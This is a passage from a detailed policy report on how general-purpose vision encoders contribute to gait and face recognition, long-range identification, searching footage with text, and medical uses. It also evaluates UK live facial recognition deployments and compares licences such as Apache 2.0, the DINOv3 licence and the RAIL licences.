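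|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGait | DINOv2 | 82.6 | 56.4 | 7.4 |
| BiggerGait | Segment Anything | 86.9 | 74.4 | 9.1 |
| BiggerGait | CLIP | 78.9 | 81.5 | 13.9 |
| BiggerGait | DINOv2 | 89.0 | 80.4 | 14.5 |
| BiggerGait | SigLIP2 | 94.3 | 85.4 | 17.7 |
| BiggerGait | SigLIP2 with extra training on gait | 95.5 | 86.8 | 22.7 |

Changing clothes can defeat a system that matches people by appearance, but it gives people little protection here. The results are weaker in the last column, where the camera angle and walking conditions varied a lot and even the best version was wrong more than three times out of four. One of the study's authors also works for Watrix, which sells gait recognition.

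BiggerGait does not need any particular encoder. With CLIP, it did about as well as with DINOv2 on two of the three datasets. If Meta had never released DINOv2, gait researchers could have used CLIP and lost some accuracy, mainly on people who had changed clothes. SigLIP2 did better than either, but its size may explain part of the lead, since the version tested has 93 million parameters and the smallest DINOv2 has 21 million. Each release may therefore have added little to gait recognition by itself.

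The comparison doesn't show how much they added together, because it includes no older system that identifies people from silhouettes alone.

General-purpose encoders may help more with night-time footage. Many security cameras switch to infrared in the dark, and software then has to match an infrared video of a person with an ordinary one. Existing programs for outlining people work poorly on infrared. In *DINOv2 Driven Gait Representation Learning for Video-Based Visible-Infrared Person Re-identification*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a frozen DINOv2 to get better outlines, and combined gait with appearance to match people. They report better matching than earlier methods on two datasets and cite round-the-clock surveillance as a reason for this line of research.

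### Identification from a distance

*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system that identifies people in video taken from up to a kilometre away or from a drone. The work received funding from IARPA, the research funding agency for the US intelligence services. The paper lists law enforcement, border security and "wide-area surveillance" among the applications. Meta's permissive licence for DINOv2 did not prevent the model's use in a system whose stated purpose was surveillance.

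FarSight tracks each person in a video, reduces the blur that turbulent air causes in distant faces, and produces separate embeddings for face, gait and body shape. It then combines the three comparisons, giving the face less weight when its image is poor. The team used BigGait with DINOv2 for gait, CLIP to train the body shape part, and a specialised network with a large face dataset for faces. A team familiar with all these models thus chose general-purpose ones only for gait and body shape, which fits the test results above.

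An earlier version of FarSight, which lacked BigGait and the CLIP-trained body model, provides a rough baseline. The table shows the percentage of clips in which each version failed to identify someone who was in the database, with the threshold set so that 1% of clips of people not in the database produced a false match. The clips are difficult because they were filmed from far away or from above, though the face is visible.

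| What the system used | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 69.7% | 57.1% |
| Gait only | 96.7% | 75.9% |
| Body shape only | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| All three | 79.2% | 44.9% |

In the earlier version, adding gait and body shape to face recognition made the system miss more people. In the current version, adding them reduced the miss rate from 57.1% to 44.9%. When the face was unusable, the miss rate fell by a similar amount, from 82.5% to 69.3%.

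The general-purpose encoders explain at most part of the improvement. The team also found a better way to combine the three scores, which reduced misses by about 6 percentage points in a separate test on an earlier version of the benchmark. A new training objective for gait reduced the gait component's misses by about 2 points. These two changes seem too small to explain the whole improvement, and much of the rest probably comes from the new gait and body models. But the whole design of those models changed along with the encoder, and nobody tested the encoder's effect separately.

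NIST also tested FarSight on this kind of footage, using a database with one frontal photograph of each person. FarSight missed 32%, while two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The commercial systems presumably used only the face, since this was a face recognition evaluation.

Even with a 32% miss rate, FarSight is not accurate enough for a live alarm. If one passer-by in 10,000 is on a watchlist, only about one alert in 150 would be correct at 68% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts, but FarSight would miss even more people. In the published tests, FarSight also processed only seven frames of high-definition video per second, fewer than most cameras record.

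FarSight is much more useful to an investigator who has a recording and time to check the results carefully. In the same set of difficult clips, 95.5% of the time the right person was among the top 20 candidates from a database of about 880 people. The test included only people who were in the database. A search for anyone else would return 20 wrong candidates.

Liu, Chimitt and colleagues also trained a version on 228 people, using only data that other researchers can obtain. On a smaller test, it missed 39.6%. Building such a system therefore doesn't require the intelligence agency's full dataset. The pretrained encoders are probably part of the reason so few people were enough.

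### Searching footage with words

CLIP can rank pictures by how well they match any phrase a user types. Someone with a large store of camera footage could use this to search for, say, a person with a yellow umbrella and a dog. With older software, they could search only for the categories its maker had trained it on. For anything else, they had to label their own examples or watch the recordings. Radford and colleagues expected this sort of niche use. General-purpose models probably add more here than to any of the identification tasks.

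How well such a search works depends on what the user looks for. The 2021 tests suggest that CLIP could find a type of scene but would often confuse a white car with a red one. Current models probably do better but can still get fine details wrong. Hou and colleagues tested how well SigLIP2 matched walking videos with descriptions of 15 characteristics, such as hair length, arm swing and limping. Without training on gait, it averaged 54.7% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. After training on labelled videos of walking people, it reached 73.3%. So a user searching for "a man with a limp" still benefits from a specialised dataset.

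A text search can also return results for a description that makes no sense. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP 10,000 photographs of faces and a set of labels that included "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", along with several animals. CLIP assigned a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. It gave an animal label to about 14% of Black faces and less than 8% of faces in every other racial group.

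The results depended heavily on which labels were available. The model gave 35% of children aged three to nine a crime or animal label, but only 4.3% after the researchers added "child" to the list. Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is a thief, but a search for "suspicious person" will still rank someone first. A system that only compares faces with a watchlist can misidentify people, but it can't label them suspicious because of how they look.

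A search engine can also become a face recognition system without anyone intending it. Bhat and Jain used CLIP embeddings to search LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, for matches to 1,000 photographs of celebrities. For 728 of them, the search returned at least three images that an automatic check classified as the same person. They then altered the 728 photographs with Fawkes and LowKey, two tools for protecting pictures from face recognition. The search still found at least one match for 84% of the photographs altered with Fawkes and 78% of those altered with LowKey. Private individuals would be harder to find because fewer pictures of them are online. Companies that offer general image search should still check whether it can be used to find people by their faces.

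None of these experiments measured how often a text search of a real camera network leads investigators to the right person. They show that such searches are possible, but it remains unclear how much they would help police and how many innocent people would appear in the results.

### When the same video serves a clinic and a camera operator

It is hard to allow medical uses of walking videos while preventing surveillance. Some researchers use silhouettes of people walking to screen for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, and others use such silhouettes to identify people.

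Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GaitProtector*, tried to separate the two uses by altering the videos to conceal the walker's identity while keeping them useful for diagnosis. On one dataset, the alteration reduced correct identification from 89.6% to 15.0%, so the protection was incomplete. On another, a scoliosis classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 74.2%, which tripled its error rate.

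The size of this trade-off is uncertain because the two results come from videos of different people. The scoliosis dataset has no identity labels, so Duan and colleagues could not measure identification accuracy on the videos they used for diagnosis. They also used silhouettes and specialised gait models rather than a general-purpose encoder.

In their gait study, Hou and colleagues trained SigLIP2, a general-purpose encoder, to recognise characteristics including uneven shoulders, a hunched back, dragging feet and limping before the final test in the table above. This training did not use the walkers' identities, but it improved identification on all three datasets. Some of the gain may have come from learning sex, height and hair, which were also among the characteristics. Even so, learning to describe how someone's body looks and moves seems to help a model recognise that person, and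 a doctor needs some of the same information.

If so, a developer probably can't make an encoder that assesses gait well for medical purposes but is useless for identifying people. As with chest X-rays, how the encoder is used depends on what someone stores with the videos. A hospital that shares silhouettes for research also shouldn't assume that removing faces and clothes makes its patients anonymous.

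### How much vision research leads to surveillance

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) studied the whole field of computer vision, using papers from its leading conference between 1990 and 2020 and the patents that cite them. *Nature* published the study in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), the study covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. In a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

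These figures come from two methods, which the 2023 version describes in detail. For the first, a team of six read the sample and recorded what kind of data each document dealt with. Among the papers, 35% were about body parts such as faces, 36% about whole bodies and 18% about "human spaces", such as homes, offices and streets. Another 1% dealt with other personal information. Only 1% were exclusively about something non-human, and the rest did not specify.

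The categories are so broad that a program that identifies office furniture counts as extracting data about humans. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance, at its most general, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. By that definition, a radiologist reading a patient's scan is conducting surveillance. Treating the 90% figure as the share of vision research that helps governments watch people would therefore greatly overestimate that share.

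The fivefold increase depends on a keyword search that counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any of several dozen terms. Some are obvious, such as "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "prisoner", but the list also includes "hand", "office", "street", "male" and "female". The researchers read ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words, such as "store". Still, a patent for a medical scanner could count simply because it mentions male and female patients.

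Most of the increase also comes from growth in the number of papers cited by patents of any kind. Among the papers in the comparison between decades, that number rose from 664 in the 1990s to 2,327 in the 2010s, while the share linked to surveillance patents rose from 50% to 79%. If the share had stayed at 50%, the number of surveillance-linked papers would still have risen 3.5-fold.

A manual check found that over 99% of the links between papers and the patents citing them were correct, and that the data included 78% of the links that existed. But a patent can cite a paper only as background, so a citation does not establish that the invention needed the paper's method. It also does not establish that a company built the product or that anyone used it to watch people.

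The study could also miss some surveillance. Security agencies and companies do not patent everything they use, and technical language can hide what a system is for. Kalluri and colleagues found papers that referred to people as "objects", and one that never mentioned humans in its text but had categories such as "person sitting" in tiny print in a figure. They therefore consider their results a possible lower bound. It is plausible that they missed unrecorded links, but their word search also included harmless patents, which the lower-bound argument doesn't correct for.

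CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition in its study of papers from 2015 to 2019. It counted research on algorithms, such as facial recognition, that someone could use to surveil individuals or groups. It noted that people often use these algorithms for harmless purposes, such as tagging friends in photographs, and that only a small part of computer vision research may be relevant to any particular concern. CSET also noted that published papers exclude classified work and companies' unpublished research.

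The *Nature* study is good evidence that analysing people is a central and foreseeable use of computer vision. A developer who releases a powerful general-purpose encoder should therefore expect someone to use it to track people. But the study doesn't show how much such a release will add to surveillance, because it did not compare new methods with the tools already available, and the papers it covers end in 2020, a year before OpenAI released CLIP.

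## Measuring what public surveillance does in practice

To judge a surveillance system, we need to know what police achieve with it, whom it harms, and what would have happened without it. Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, has the most complete records, many of them from Britain.

Those records concern specialised software. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Essex Police used Corsight's Apollo 4. The figures therefore show what happens when police use face recognition in public, but not how much of that effect a general-purpose vision model would add.

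### How many faces police scan for each arrest

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR DEPLOYMENTS 2026* (2026) logs 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October. Its rows total about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 1,496 arrests. The number of faces is an estimate and presumably counts people again each time they pass a camera.

Other deployments had very different results. The Croydon figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The Essex figures come from da Costa's *Essex Police Pauses Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias Concerns*, and the figures for the British Transport Police, which polices the railways, come from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The Norwich result comes from Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026), an issue of a daily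 newsletter.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, January to mid-October 2026 | 4.65 million | 1,496 | 3,100 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2026 (part of the London total) | 293,000 | 129 | 2,300 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| Essex, August 2024 to February 2025 | 1.3 million | 48 | 27,000 |
| British Transport Police trial | over 500,000 | 0 | – |
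| Norwich, November 2026 | over 7,000 | 0 | – |

Getting no alerts in Norwich was a poor result for an afternoon of police work, but one afternoon is too small a sample to judge the technology. McMillan (2026) reports in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* that police in Peterborough scanned 56,534 faces and got ten alerts. At that rate, a crowd of 7,000 would produce 1.2 alerts on average, and about 29% of such crowds would produce none. The Met also had two deployments in August without an alert.

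Chance is much less likely to explain the result of the railway trial, which cost £320,000 and led to one false match and no arrests. At the Peterborough rate, 500,000 faces would have produced nearly 90 alerts.

Part of the difference between forces may come from their watchlists. The Met's list usually had 17,000 to 19,000 people on it, and Peterborough's had fewer than 600. A longer list gives the cameras more people to find, but it may also include people whom police have less reason to look for.

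An arrest is also only a rough measure of benefit. By September 2025, the Met's live deployments had led to more than 1,400 arrests, and more than 1,000 of those arrested had been charged or cautioned, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Police would have caught some of them anyway. The cameras clearly made a difference for a woman in Croydon who had been at large for more than 20 years, but their benefit is less clear when police could have found the person at home the following week. To separate these cases, a force could record how long each person had been wanted and how often officers had already looked for them.

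The choice of figures can also change the impression. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) reports that police at Notting Hill Carnival used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The Met's log shows 129 arrests at the Carnival, so the government's example covers only a small part of the cameras' use there. Of the 86 people stopped, 79 were not arrested for any breach. A supporter would say that the register exists so that police can check on them, while an opponent would say that police stopped 79 people who were obeying the law.

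### How often an alert is right

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the software has a sensitivity of 90%. It will flag nine of the ten. The number of other people it flags depends on the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
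| 1 in 270,000 | 9 | about 0.4 | 96% |

Even a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would make more than nine in ten of the alerts wrong. The last row uses the Met's rate for 2026, when police confirmed 17 false alerts among 4.65 million faces.

99.4% of the Met's alerts were correct. This share is higher than in the example because people on the watchlist were more common, with about 62 true alerts per 100,000 faces. Police classed about 50 of the true alerts as unconfirmed, but even if all of those were wrong, nearly 98% of alerts would have been correct.

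The software compared each face with about 18,000 others, so the Met had roughly one false alert per five billion comparisons. Sony and colleagues tested general-purpose encoders on faces at a false-match rate of 1%, which is about 50 million times higher.

The Met's log doesn't record how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. To measure that, someone has to send known people past the cameras. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a test in which Cambridge researchers did this with 188 actors, and the Essex system identified about half of them. If the sensitivity in the example were 50%, police would find five of the ten people on the watchlist instead of nine. A system can therefore have a very low rate of false alerts and still miss many of the people on the watchlist.

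Officers review each alert before they decide whether to stop someone. In the year to September 2025, the Met had ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. If officers in the example also dismissed 40% of false alerts, the 100 false alerts in the first row would lead to 60 wrongful stops, and 13% of stops would be correct. The ten in the second row would lead to six wrongful stops, and 60% of stops would be correct.

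Ten cases are too few to estimate reliably how often officers catch mistakes. The result would probably also change with the threshold. The false matches that pass a strict threshold look very much like someone on the list, so they are the hardest for a person to reject. A looser threshold would add mistakes that are easier to spot, but officers would have far more alerts to review and might pay less attention to each.

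Review can't catch someone the software failed to flag. It also can't correct a watchlist that includes the wrong people, because their faces do match the pictures on it. Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) cites a *Liverpool Echo* report that Merseyside Police unlawfully holds at least 300,000 mugshots it should have deleted. If a force uses such pictures in its searches, an accurate match can lead to a stop that should not have happened.

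### Whether the cameras reduced crime

The Met's most ambitious claim concerns Croydon, in south London, where it attached cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at two sites. Officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations over six months. The Met reports that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, and that offences involving violence against women and girls were 21% lower.

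The Met did not report what happened in similar places without the cameras, so these figures do not show how much of the fall the cameras caused. If crime had also fallen by 8% in comparable town centres, the cameras could account for only about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall. If crime had risen by 5% in those places, the cameras' effect could be larger than the fall the Met reported.

The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime in places with unusually high rates often falls back towards normal whatever police do. Specialist officers and neighbourhood teams were also present throughout each operation, and they may have prevented crime even without the software.

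Some of the benefit may also have been hidden because police had already used camera vans in Croydon. Lawyer Monthly reported 249 arrests from deployments there since January 2024. The comparison year therefore probably included some face recognition, so the fall would reflect the switch from vans to fixed cameras more than the overall effect of using cameras.

The result also depends on which area is measured. The Met earlier reported a 12% fall for Fairfield Ward, which includes part of the town centre, and acknowledged that the season and other police work can affect crime.

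At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for about 100 hours, or just over 2% of the six months. If they caused most of the fall, their effect must have continued while they were off. That is possible, since an arrested offender may be unable to commit more crimes, and 61% of the offences linked to the arrests had taken place in Croydon. The Spectator Australia favours another explanation, that the cameras deterred offenders by making them expect to be caught. Criminologists have good evidence that this expectation reduces crime in general, but the Croydon figures do not show whether it did so here.

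Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, questioned the Met's claim that the Croydon cameras had produced only one false alert, because the Met had not released its full evaluation by June 2026. The deployment log supports the claim for the second half of the pilot. It lists 12 deployments at North End in Croydon between January and March, with 89 arrests and one false alert, on 9 January.

Better-designed studies have so far found less benefit from live facial recognition. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, cites a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime in Essex during or after deployments. The study tests the effect on crime more directly than Croydon's before-and-after figures do, but Essex made far fewer arrests per face scanned than London, so the result may not apply to London.

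An earlier comparison of police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice found that they had not produced clear evidence of operational benefits, Computer Weekly reported. The study covered ten London trials from 2016 to 2019 and 69 in South Wales from 2017 to 2020, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*. After 79 trials, the two forces should have been able to say what they had gained. But the lack of clear evidence could be due to badly designed trials as much as useless cameras, and the technology has changed since.

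A convincing trial would resemble the Swedish study of breast screening. Police could pair similar town centres and choose at random which one in each pair gets cameras. They would send the same number of officers to both, because otherwise the trial would also measure the effect of extra officers. They would also count crimes in neighbouring streets, in case offenders moved there. The Met carries out several hundred deployments a year, which gives it enough opportunities to run such a trial.

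Such a trial should also record how much money and how many officer-hours the deployments use. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) summarises a report in which Garbett, a Green Party member of the Assembly, asks the Met to publish the full cost of its deployments. Without a record of officer-hours, nobody can tell whether the same officers would have made more arrests by working through a list of addresses.

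### Harms that better accuracy would reduce

The most direct harm is that police stop the wrong person. In February 2024, a camera near London Bridge station wrongly identified Shaun Thompson as a suspect. He described the stop that followed as "intimidating" and "aggressive". The length of a stop, which the Metropolitan Police reports, is therefore a poor measure of how bad it was for the person stopped. A court later ruled the force's use of the cameras lawful, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

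The Met says that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false live alert. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) mentions that campaigners cite a man who was wrongly arrested after a face match. Both statements could be true, because police also use face recognition to search recorded images, and the live figures leave out wrongful arrests from those searches. Counting wrongful arrests requires records from both systems. Shops that use face recognition against theft have also falsely flagged customers, and those cases don't appear in police records.

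London had one false alert for every 88 arrests in 2026. We can't judge whether that is a good ratio without knowing how often police stop the wrong person when they rely on a printed photograph or a description. Essex Police (2026) argues that live facial recognition is often less intrusive than other ways of identifying people. That is plausible, since a vague description can lead officers to stop many people who fit it, but a force should support the argument with figures for both methods.

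#### Errors by race and sex

A system can treat groups unequally in two ways. It can produce more false alerts for one group, so police stop more innocent people from that group. It can also be more sensitive for one group, so offenders from that group are more likely to be caught than other offenders. The recent concerns in London are mainly about false alerts, and those in Essex are about sensitivity.

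Of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, eight involved Black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. How well chance explains the imbalance depends on who walked past the cameras. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if half of the passers-by were Black, but about 0.2% of the time if 30% were. The Met could settle much of this argument by estimating what share of the people it scans are Black.

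A racial imbalance in false matches that is too large to be chance could come from the watchlist, even if the software recognises Black faces as well as others. Software tends to confuse people who look alike, so a Black man who walks past has more chances of a false match if the watchlist includes many Black men. The effect on the person stopped is the same whatever the cause, but the cause matters to the police because new software would not fix a problem that comes from the watchlist.

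An audit by the UK's data protection regulator revealed that Essex Police had paused its deployments after finding possible risks to accuracy and fairness. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes the audit, the Cambridge evaluation and a separate test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the government's measurement institute. The Cambridge researchers found that the system identified their actors at different rates depending on race and sex. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, told Computer Weekly that, with the cameras set up as Essex had them, an offender who passed them was more likely to be identified if they were Black.

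The NPL found that the system was most likely to match Black men correctly and least likely to match white men correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Although Da Costa describes the two tests as contradictory, their results on race point in the same direction and differ only on whether the difference could be due to chance. A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that the groups fare equally, especially if the test was small.

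Experts told Liberty Investigates that training the software too heavily on Black faces might have caused the difference, and that changing its settings might correct it. If so, engineers can reduce this harm. But Essex found the problem only after months of public use. Big Brother Watch accuses the force of relying on the company's claims and deploying a system it had not tested itself. Any force could avoid this by testing the system with actors, at the threshold it intends to use, before its first deployment.

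### Harms that better accuracy would increase

Other harms come from identifying people correctly. Police or anyone else who can reliably find a person can do so for bad reasons as well as good ones, and better software makes people easier to find.

American licence-plate readers provide the clearest recent evidence of misuse by officers. These cameras record passing cars, and police can search the records to see where a car has been. The 26 November 2026 issue of Crow's Nest lists local reports of officers in four police departments being investigated, charged or arrested for misusing this data. One former officer in Sunnyside, Washington, is charged with stalking after 189 searches, and a sergeant in North Little Rock, Arkansas, reportedly looked up his ex-girlfriends. More accurate cameras would have made these officers' searches more successful.

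Plate readers and face recognition systems keep different records. The Met says it immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not trigger an alert, so an officer cannot later use that data to trace an ex-partner's movements. A system that stored everyone's embeddings would allow this kind of search. We can't judge how common misuse is from news reports, because they cover only the cases that someone discovered. A police force can get a better estimate by logging every search with a reason and checking a random sample.

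Accurate systems also affect people who have done nothing wrong but are on a watchlist. Over a third of the Met's alerts in 2026 led to no action, although almost all of them had identified the right person. The log doesn't record why, but some of these people may have been complying with court conditions, like most of the sex offenders whom police stopped at the Carnival. Someone who remains on the list for years could face repeated checks, and better software would identify them more often.

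Opponents object even to scanning people who never trigger an alert. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch says the technology "treats millions of innocent people like suspects". Supporters reply that a momentary comparison followed by deletion does a passer-by very little harm. More accurate software would not settle this disagreement, because the dispute is about whether police should check everyone to find a few people. The scale of this checking is about 3,100 faces per arrest in London and about 27,000 in Essex.

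It is especially hard to measure whether people avoid protests or other lawful activities because of the cameras. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which most Londoners raised concerns about live facial recognition. In another survey, for the London mayor's policing office, 85% supported using it to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. Someone can hold both views, wanting police to catch a rapist but worrying about how else they will use the cameras. Neither survey shows whether anyone avoided lawful activities because of them.

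Researchers could study behaviour directly by comparing attendance at similar events with and without announced cameras, or by asking people who stayed away why. They would need to separate the effect of the cameras from that of the police officers and vans that come with them. Researchers studying protests would also need police records to name the event for every deployment. The Met's event deployments in 2026 included football matches and the Carnival, but its entry for King's Cross on 16 May, when cameras scanned 13,111 faces, does not name the event.

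The harms of accurate identification also grow as police find new uses for it. In November 2026, the Met began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can photograph suspects with a phone, without their consent, and search a database of a million custody images (Crow's Nest, *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…*, 2026, citing *The Independent*). The database is more than 50 times as large as the street watchlist, so at the same threshold each innocent person would have many more chances of being falsely matched. A more accurate system would reduce that risk, but it would also let officers identify many more people who had chosen not to give their names.

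## Choosing how to release and license the model

A developer that has trained a general-purpose vision model can keep it, rent out access to it or give away the weights, with or without conditions. This choice affects who can use the model and how much the developer can change later. Licence conditions are often poorly suited to medicine and surveillance. For example, Meta's licence for DINOv3 does not mention police, while a popular licence meant to prevent harmful uses forbids software that interprets medical results.

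### Five ways to release a model

The table starts with the option that leaves the developer most control.

| Option | Hospital laboratory | Surveillance vendor | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Needs another model | Needs another model | Everything, since it can still release later |
| Hosted service with a usage policy | Needs no hardware, but sends scans to an outside company | Can use the service until the provider notices | Can cut off a customer or change the rules |
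| Weights on application | Can run the model locally after approval | Needs approval, or a copy from someone else | Can refuse new applicants, but not retrieve copies |
| Open weights with use restrictions | Can run the model locally if the terms allow medical use | Can run it locally, but may breach the licence | Can end the licence of a user it catches |
| Open weights under a permissive licence | Can run, change and sell the model | Can run, change and sell the model | Only the terms of future versions |

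Withholding a model prevents surveillance only if vendors can't get an equivalent. Siméoni and colleagues report that training the largest DINOv3 took 61,440 GPU-hours on H100 chips. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, that comes to about $184,000, which many companies and governments could afford. The true cost would be higher, because a company would also need engineers, trial runs and a huge supply of images. But Meta has published the method and the training code. A developer that wanted to withhold the capability would have to keep the method and code secret too, which would prevent medical researchers from reusing them the way they reused DINOv2's method to build UNI and RAD-DINO.

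A hosted service keeps the weights on the provider's computers. Customers send images and receive results, so the provider can monitor use, refuse a customer or change the rules for everyone. In June 2020, Amazon imposed a one-year ban on police use of Rekognition, its hosted face recognition service, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. No developer could do this with weights that police had already downloaded. The same control is a risk for hospitals, which may lose a tool they rely on when the rules change. Hosting probably deters surveillance vendors more than hospitals, because a camera network would have to upload video continuously.

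Google offered REMEDIS, its 2023 medical model, on application through PhysioNet, a site for sharing medical research data. Users need an approved account, a course on research with human data and a signed agreement, as Azizi, Freyberg and colleagues explain in *Medical AI Research Foundations* (2023). The terms, Google's *Medical AI Foundations Checkpoints*, allow research but not patient care, such as reading a patient's scan. Google may suspend a user's access if it reasonably suspects that the use could harm someone, but suspension doesn't remove the downloaded model from the user's computer.

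A developer can combine these options. Meta asked people to give their contact details and wait for approval before downloading DINOv3, although its terms are much looser than those for REMEDIS. A developer can also start with a strict licence and relax it later. Meta released DINOv2 for non-commercial use only, then switched to a permissive licence a few months later after users asked for one. Meta can't reverse that switch, because the permissive licence is irrevocable for people who keep to its terms.

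### What the licences allow

That permissive licence is Apache 2.0, which lets people run, change and sell DINOv2 for any purpose if they pass on the licence and keep its notices. It clearly allows both diagnosis in a hospital and surveillance by the team behind FarSight, the long-range identification system.

OpenAI released CLIP under the MIT licence, which is similarly permissive. OpenAI treats surveillance and facial recognition as out of scope, however accurate the model is, in CLIP's model card, which describes the model and its proper use. But a user who ignores the card does not break the licence, so OpenAI's clearest statement on surveillance has little or no legal force.

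#### DINOv3 and SAM 3

Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) lets people use, change and redistribute the model for free, including in commercial products. Users must obey the law, including privacy and data protection law, and may not reverse engineer the model. Anyone who passes on DINOv3, or a model derived from it, must use the same licence and display the words "Built with DINOv3". Researchers must acknowledge the model in their publications.

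The main restriction in the DINOv3 licence covers activities under ITAR, the US arms export rules, and "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls, including those related to" the military, nuclear industries, espionage, guns and illegal weapons. This could ban all military and espionage uses, or only those that trade controls already prohibit. The broad reading would bar an intelligence agency from using DINOv3 to identify people from a drone, but the narrow one might allow a US agency to do so with an American university, provided they broke no trade control.

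The DINOv3 licence does not contain the words "police", "surveillance" or "biometric", so civilian police may use the model for live face recognition wherever the law allows it. The licence does require users to obey privacy law. A vendor that breaks that law therefore also breaks its agreement with Meta, which can then end the licence. This requirement restricts vendors very little in countries where privacy law is weak.

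Meta's *SAM License* (2025) covers SAM 3, a version of the Segment Anything Model, and has the same use restrictions almost word for word. It drops the requirement to display the model's name, which makes it harder to tell when a vendor uses SAM 3.

#### Responsible AI Licences

Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) are meant to address dual use directly. The RAIL Initiative promotes these licences. Its best-known one, the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, lets anyone use and redistribute a model but requires a list of forbidden uses to accompany every copy and every derived model.

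The list of forbidden uses includes providing "medical advice and medical results interpretation" and generating information for law enforcement, immigration or the administration of justice. The medical clause also appears in a licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licences. Software that sorts scans by urgency interprets medical results, so on a plain reading the licence forbids the hospital's use as well as the police's. Either could ask the licensor for an exception, which the RAIL Initiative suggests for uses that are unlikely to do harm.

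The law enforcement clause is also unclear. Its examples concern predicting whether someone will commit a crime, so a vendor could argue that it does not cover finding a person the police already want. In the blog post *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) asks whether developers want to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it".

Other RAILs prohibit different uses. Edge Impulse's *Responsible AI License* forbids users to build facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV footage. This would bar a company from scraping millions of strangers' faces, but not a police force from using its own custody photographs. It is unclear whether a shop would be "scraping" if it took a few stills of suspected thieves from its own cameras.

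*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) covers 1.7 million model licences on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) applied to 12.1% of models and open-source licences to 61.5%. The study also found that people who wrote new RAILs had added, removed and reworded clauses. So a hospital or vendor has to read the particular licence to know which uses it allows.

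#### A licence for medical models

Google's licence for Health AI Developer Foundations, its collection of medical models, allows diagnosis but restricts surveillance. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) let developers adapt the models for patient care if they obtain any approval that a health regulator requires. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, with no exception for police. It doesn't name facial recognition, but the ban seems to cover live systems, which check every passer-by without asking for consent. The same rules apply to downloaded and hosted models.

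These terms still leave hospitals with some uncertainty. The policy forbids automated decisions in healthcare, although it lists them under a heading about misleading content. A tool that advises a radiologist seems to be allowed, but one that reorders the radiologist's queue by itself might not be. Google may also end the agreement if it reasonably decides that a hospital's use of the model might lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. A hospital could therefore lose the right to use the model even if it had used the model safely.

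#### Four users

The table shows how these terms apply to four users, all assumed to obey the law: a hospital that sorts scans by urgency, a police force that uses live face recognition, an intelligence agency that identifies people by gait, and a shop that checks customers against a watchlist of suspected thieves.

| Terms | Scan triage | Police live recognition | Agency's gait project | Shop's watchlist |
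|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (Apache 2.0) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| DINOv3 and SAM 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden on a broad reading | Allowed |
| BigScience Open RAIL-M | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Unclear |
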